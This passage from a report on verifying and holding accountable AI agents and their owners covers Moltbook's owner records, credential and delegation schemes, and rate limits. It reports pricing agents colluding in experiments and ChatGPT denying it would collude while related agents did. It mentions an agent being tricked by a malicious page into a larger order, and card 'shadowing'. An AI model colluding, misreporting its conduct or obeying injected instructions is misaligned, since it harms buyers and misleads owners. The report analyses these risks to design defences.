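Investigators who know an agent's owner can ask which model it uses and request its instructions and logs. The instructions matter because a few lines of them changed prices substantially in Fish and colleagues' experiments. With the same model and instructions, investigators could rerun the agent and see whether it also raised prices against a different rival.

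An ownership record also lets a site set limits per owner. *MoltGraph* found 2,328 agents linked to the X account of Matt Schlicht, Moltbook's founder, who created many of them to maintain and test the site. The owner with the next most agents had four. If Moltbook counted votes by owner, Schlicht's agents would share one vote, but five owners who had agreed to upvote one another's posts would still have five votes.

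Sanctions are harder to assess. Cahyono's fines had an uneven effect on the agents, but punishment may still work if a site or a court punishes the owner instead. An owner who wants to avoid liability can act directly by rewriting the instructions, erasing the agent's memory, switching to another model or setting prices by hand.

Some of these measures have experimental support. Erasing both agents' memories ended collusion in Cahyono's tests. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. But instructions alone may not be enough. Cahyono cites a simulated-market experiment in which a written rule against collusion was unreliable, while an enforced one worked.

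As with vouching, deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the size of the penalty. An accurate ownership record raises that chance, because an owner can't abandon one account and continue under another name. The record doesn't help much if investigators can't recognise collusion.

Other owners may not know that their agents are colluding. Fish and colleagues describe a careful merchant who asks ChatGPT whether it would collude with other sellers. When they tested this in October 2024, it said no, although agents based on a version of the same model had already charged high prices in their experiments. Punishing only deliberate collusion would miss this merchant. A rule that made owners check their agents' prices would give them a reason to look for collusion. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, has taken a similar position: "'The model did it' is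 not compliance."

None of these experiments put a real owner at risk of a penalty, so they can't show how strong the deterrent would be. It would probably work best on companies with a business to protect, and least well on someone whose only connection to an agent is a throwaway X account.

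## What would stronger vouching add, and at what price?

A throwaway X account is easy to replace, so technology companies, payment networks and standards bodies are working on stronger ways to tie an agent to a person. They all promise "verified" agents, but a credential can confirm four things: who issued the agent's software, who owns the agent, that the owner is one distinct human, and that the owner authorised a particular action.

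### An order and a review

Suppose that Maria's agent orders a €300 coffee machine from an online shop and, two weeks later, posts a five-star review of it.

| What a credential attests | What the shop learns about the order | What readers of the review still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Who issued the software | Which company published the agent | Whose opinion this is |
| Who owns the agent | The agent is Maria's | Whether Maria asked for the review or has other accounts |
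| The owner is one distinct human | A real person is behind the agent | Who she is and whether she approved the review |
| The owner authorised this action | Maria approved this machine at this price | Whether she approved nine more reviews under other names |

The shop mostly needs proof of authorisation, so that Maria can't later dispute the charge. It loses nothing if she has three other accounts that also pay. A review site mostly needs proof that each reviewer is a different person, because ten reviews are worth more if they come from ten people. Even a review that passes all four checks may be dishonest, since the manufacturer could have paid Maria to approve it.

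### Signed cards show who published an agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol, originally from Google, that lets agents built by different companies send each other tasks. Each agent's publisher puts an "agent card" at a standard web address. The card lists the agent's name and skills, where to send requests and how to log in. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains how a publisher can sign one:

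1. The publisher rewrites the card in a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same text.
2. The publisher signs that text with a private key and attaches the signature.
3. A program that fetches the card puts it into the standard form again and obtains the publisher's public key.
4. The program checks the signature against the text. Changing a single character of the content makes the check fail.

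Signing an agent's card helps against "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address that receives the work. But the attacker can sign the altered card with their own key, and that signature will also be valid. The receiving side therefore needs a list of signers it trusts and, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out, a rule for handling revoked keys. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) adds that publishers write their own cards and no third party confirms that an agent behaves as its card describes.

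Signing is also optional. In AG2, a toolkit for building agents, developers have to turn on card signing and signature checking separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. Lumar's *A2A agent card* reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have built A2A into their agent platforms and that more than 150 organisations support it, but that Lumar could not identify any card publisher on the open web. These figures cover A2A as a whole, so they don't show how many cards are signed.

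### Authorising one order

Many agents use someone else's credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. If Maria's agent logs in to a shop's website with her password, the shop can't tell the agent from Maria. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends an access token that names both the user and the agent.

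South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to do this with the technology behind "sign in with" buttons:

1. Maria logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token about her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider, and the agent gets a token of its own.
3. She signs a third token that refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and it can tell a shop where to check whether she has withdrawn it.
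4. The shop verifies all three tokens before accepting the order.

South and colleagues argue that the limits must be rules that ordinary software can enforce, because a language model may misread a phrase such as "sensitive data". Maria could write that she wants a decent coffee machine for up to €300, have a model turn this into a formal rule, and approve the rule herself. If a malicious web page then tricked her agent into ordering a €900 machine, the shop would refuse the order. The rule would not stop the agent from buying a bad machine for €300.

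Payment systems can tie a user's permission to a single purchase. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), users of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) authorise a transaction with a signed "mandate" containing a hash, a short code computed from the transaction details. If anyone changes the price or the item, the hash no longer matches.

A payment system might accept a genuine mandate twice, and *Provable Authority* cites an extension to AP2 that makes each mandate usable only once. Spending limits can fail in a similar way. If Maria allows €500 in total and two €300 orders arrive at the same moment, the system may check each against the full €500 and approve both. The protocol in *Provable Authority* prevents this by reserving the first €300 before it checks the second order.

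Maria could also approve each action herself. Gervais (2026) argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that a biometric check should show that somebody is there and also link a deliberate approval to a specific action. Burt (2026) reports in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* that one company, Token, has introduced fingerprint approval for agents. This may work for a coffee machine, but not for an agent that wakes dozens of times a day to post on Moltbook. South and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without reading.

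Delegation gets harder when Maria's agent passes the task to a second agent, which passes it to a third. Each step should narrow the permission. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues had found no production-ready standard that would let the shop trace such a chain back to Maria.

On Moltbook, a signed approval for every post would give researchers some of the information Li tried to infer from timing. It would show that an owner had approved a post, though not who had thought of it. But most owners would probably sign one general permission to post about anything, which wouldn't show who decided on any particular post.

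### One credential per person

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a way to count people without naming them. It has two stages:

1. Maria applies to an issuer, such as a government. The issuer checks that she is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. The evidence usually depends on something that happened offline, such as getting a passport.
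2. When she opens an account on a website, her device proves that she holds a valid credential that she has not yet used there. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The website receives a pseudonym that Maria uses only on that site. The issuer doesn't learn where she used the credential, and two websites can't use it to tell that they share a customer.

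Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that none of them controls everyone's access. But one person could then get a credential from each issuer, which loosens the limit. If Moltbook accepted five issuers and allowed one agent per credential, an operator would need at least 263 people to get the 1,314 accounts for February's flood, instead of 1,314. Recruiting them would still be much harder than buying phone codes at ten cents each.

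An agent could carry proof that it acts for a credential holder. The website could then detect that ten agents had the same owner, and a ban would stop that owner from returning with an eleventh under the same credential. But Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential alone can't identify the owner, so the victim of a false accusation still wouldn't learn whom to sue.

The product closest to this idea is AgentKit, from the identity company World (formerly Worldcoin), which uses biometrics to verify people. It launched on 17 March 2026, according to *World AgentKit Explained* (Niels, 2026). AgentLair (2026) describes how it works. The owner scans a code with World's app and signs a delegation, which adds the agent's wallet (in effect, a cryptographic key) to a public list called AgentBook. The agent then uses that key to sign a fresh challenge with every request.

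World tested AgentKit by selling 500 hats, limited to one per verified human. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that buyers in four countries claimed all 500 and that creating extra agents did not let anyone buy more. The test showed that the system can apply a limit to each owner rather than each agent. It didn't show what happens when people rent out their verified identities, because few people would do that for a hat. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World has since moved into banking, where fraud pays better.

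### Registries and standards

Meta presented Moltbook's record of agent ownership as part of what it was buying. According to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*, Meta's Vishal Shah wrote that Moltbook had established "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". That description is generous, because only a single post on X ties an agent to its owner. Even with a perfect registry, the shop would know only that the agent was Maria's, not that she wanted a coffee machine.

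A Meta spokesperson also praised Moltbook's "always-on directory" of agents. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* noted in March that it was unclear whether a consumer product would follow. Meta could tie agents more firmly to their owners by asking owners to claim them with Facebook or Instagram accounts, which many people have had for years and would not want to lose. This would also let Meta link an agent's activity to everything else the company knows about the owner.

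Work on common standards has started in several places:

- **United States.** In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity of software agents, and a government initiative on agent standards began. By April, according to Otsuka and colleagues, NIST had given no guidance on implementation, and there was no federal law on AI identity.
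- **China.** 張 (2026), in *AI代理2026社交網絡*, reports that China approved seven national standards for connecting agents in June. They cover identity codes for agents and ways for agents to find one another. The article gets Moltbook's launch date wrong, so its details need some caution.
- **FIDO Alliance.** FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body known for passkeys, announced a working group on agent authentication on 28 April. It is also developing payment standards based on AP2, which Google is handing over to it, and on a similar system from Mastercard.

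FIDO's work is mainly about delegation and payments, so it is likely to help Maria's shop sooner than it helps a review site or Moltbook. The work is also unfinished. In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the question of who is really behind an agent's transaction was still unresolved.

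### What stronger proof costs

The better a registry identifies owners, the more damage a leak does. Tran reports that Moltbook's open database exposed private messages and almost 35,000 owners' email addresses. The site could replace the exposed API keys, but it couldn't make the messages private again. A leak of passports or face scans would be worse, because people can't easily replace them.

Personhood credentials reduce this risk because the issuer stores as little as possible. But it must keep enough data to recognise someone who applies twice. It must also replace lost credentials, and if it does so too readily, people can collect several by pretending to lose them.

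*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft internet standard, would let an agent reveal some facts on its agent card and hide others. Someone could then learn that Maria's agent has permission to spend €300 without learning her name. Such measures limit only what the credential itself reveals. Adler and colleagues point out that websites can still track people through their browsers, and that people may speak less freely if they merely suspect that a credential identifies them.

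Some people can't get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity that they can use online. They suggest making credentials optional and requiring them only for extra features. But they also expect owners with nothing to hide to verify their agents, which would make every unverified agent look suspicious. If they are right, an optional credential will become hard to refuse, and agents whose owners can't get one, such as refugees without papers, will look much like spammers' agents.

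People who have a credential can rent it out. If websites don't limit how many accounts each credential can open, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand the account to a machine. Even with a limit, the privacy protection helps people who rent out their credentials, because websites can't compare pseudonyms and so a ban on one site doesn't follow the person to the next. Someone who rented out a credential on fifty sites for $1 each would earn $50 and lose only accounts they never wanted. Repeating the check at regular intervals would help, but honest owners would have to go through it too.

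Credentials also give power to whoever issues them. A hostile government could deny them to dissidents, and a corrupt issuer could create them for people who don't exist. Websites gain power as well, because someone who breaks a rule by accident can no longer start again with a new account.

The companies writing the standards know the problem well, but several of them sell agents or earn money from payments. The FIDO Alliance lists members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI as chairs of its authentication group, and members from Visa and Mastercard as chairs of its payments group. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and also co-founded World. Adler and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, disclose this connection and say they don't endorse any particular system.

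### The case for light friction

A site can instead leave owners unnamed and limit what an unproven agent can do. This creates no register of people to leak and excludes nobody for lack of a passport. If a limit is too strict, the site can loosen it the same day.

Suppose a new agent may publish five comments a day for its first 30 days and 100 a day after that. If moderators take three days to catch a spammer, a new account can publish 15 comments instead of 300. At the earlier estimate of 61 cents per account, each comment costs the spammer about 4 cents instead of 0.2 cents. That is close to the five cents that fake comments sell for on other platforms. The limit would not affect an honest agent that comments twice a day.

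A patient operator can wait out the probation. To sustain a flood the size of February's with accounts that each last three days after probation, they would need 438 new accounts a day and about 13,140 more on probation at any time. Waiting adds little to the operator's costs, but it gives the site a month to notice the accounts. The site could also count toward probation only the days on which an agent posted something that established members found useful. Moltbook's own limits on new agents are weak evidence of how well probation works, because they took effect just as a wave of token collectors joined.

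Pseudonymous reputation goes further by letting an agent build up a record under the same cryptographic key while its owner stays anonymous. Base's *Agent Registration* describes a working registry on the blockchain network Base, where agents sign their requests and others can look up their reputation before dealing with them. A record of forty paid orders may be more useful to the shop than Maria's name. She also has a reason to protect that record, and Friedman and Resnick's model relies on that incentive.

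Reputation is easy to fake if one operator's agents can praise each other. 張 describes a proposed score, the Composite Reliability Index, that takes account of the size of an agent's deals, the range of its trading partners and how long it has been active. But twenty partners don't amount to a range if the same person runs them all, so the score works only if each of those accounts requires money or time.

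A site could ask reviewers for proof of purchase. AP2 already produces receipts, which need not reveal the buyer's name to readers. A stranger would then have to buy the €300 machine to post a fake review. A manufacturer could buy its own machine and get most of the money back, but if the shop kept 15%, each fake review would still cost €45, compared with about ten cents for a fake account.

Adler and colleagues point out that limits meant for spammers also hinder honest users, and that subscription fees don't stop very profitable fraud. A cap on activity doesn't stop a single fraudulent €10,000 order either. To prevent that, the shop needs the owner's signed approval, however good the agent's reputation is.

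A site can apply different checks to different actions. It could let an unnamed agent post five comments a day, require a personhood credential before counting its vote in a poll, and require a signed mandate before it spends money. Maria would then have to prove something about herself only when her agent voted or spent money.

Rate limits also somewhat limit collusion between genuine owners, which none of the four credentials prevents. If five restaurant owners agree to praise one another, a cap of two reviews each per month would restrict them to ten a month in total, even if nobody discovered the agreement.
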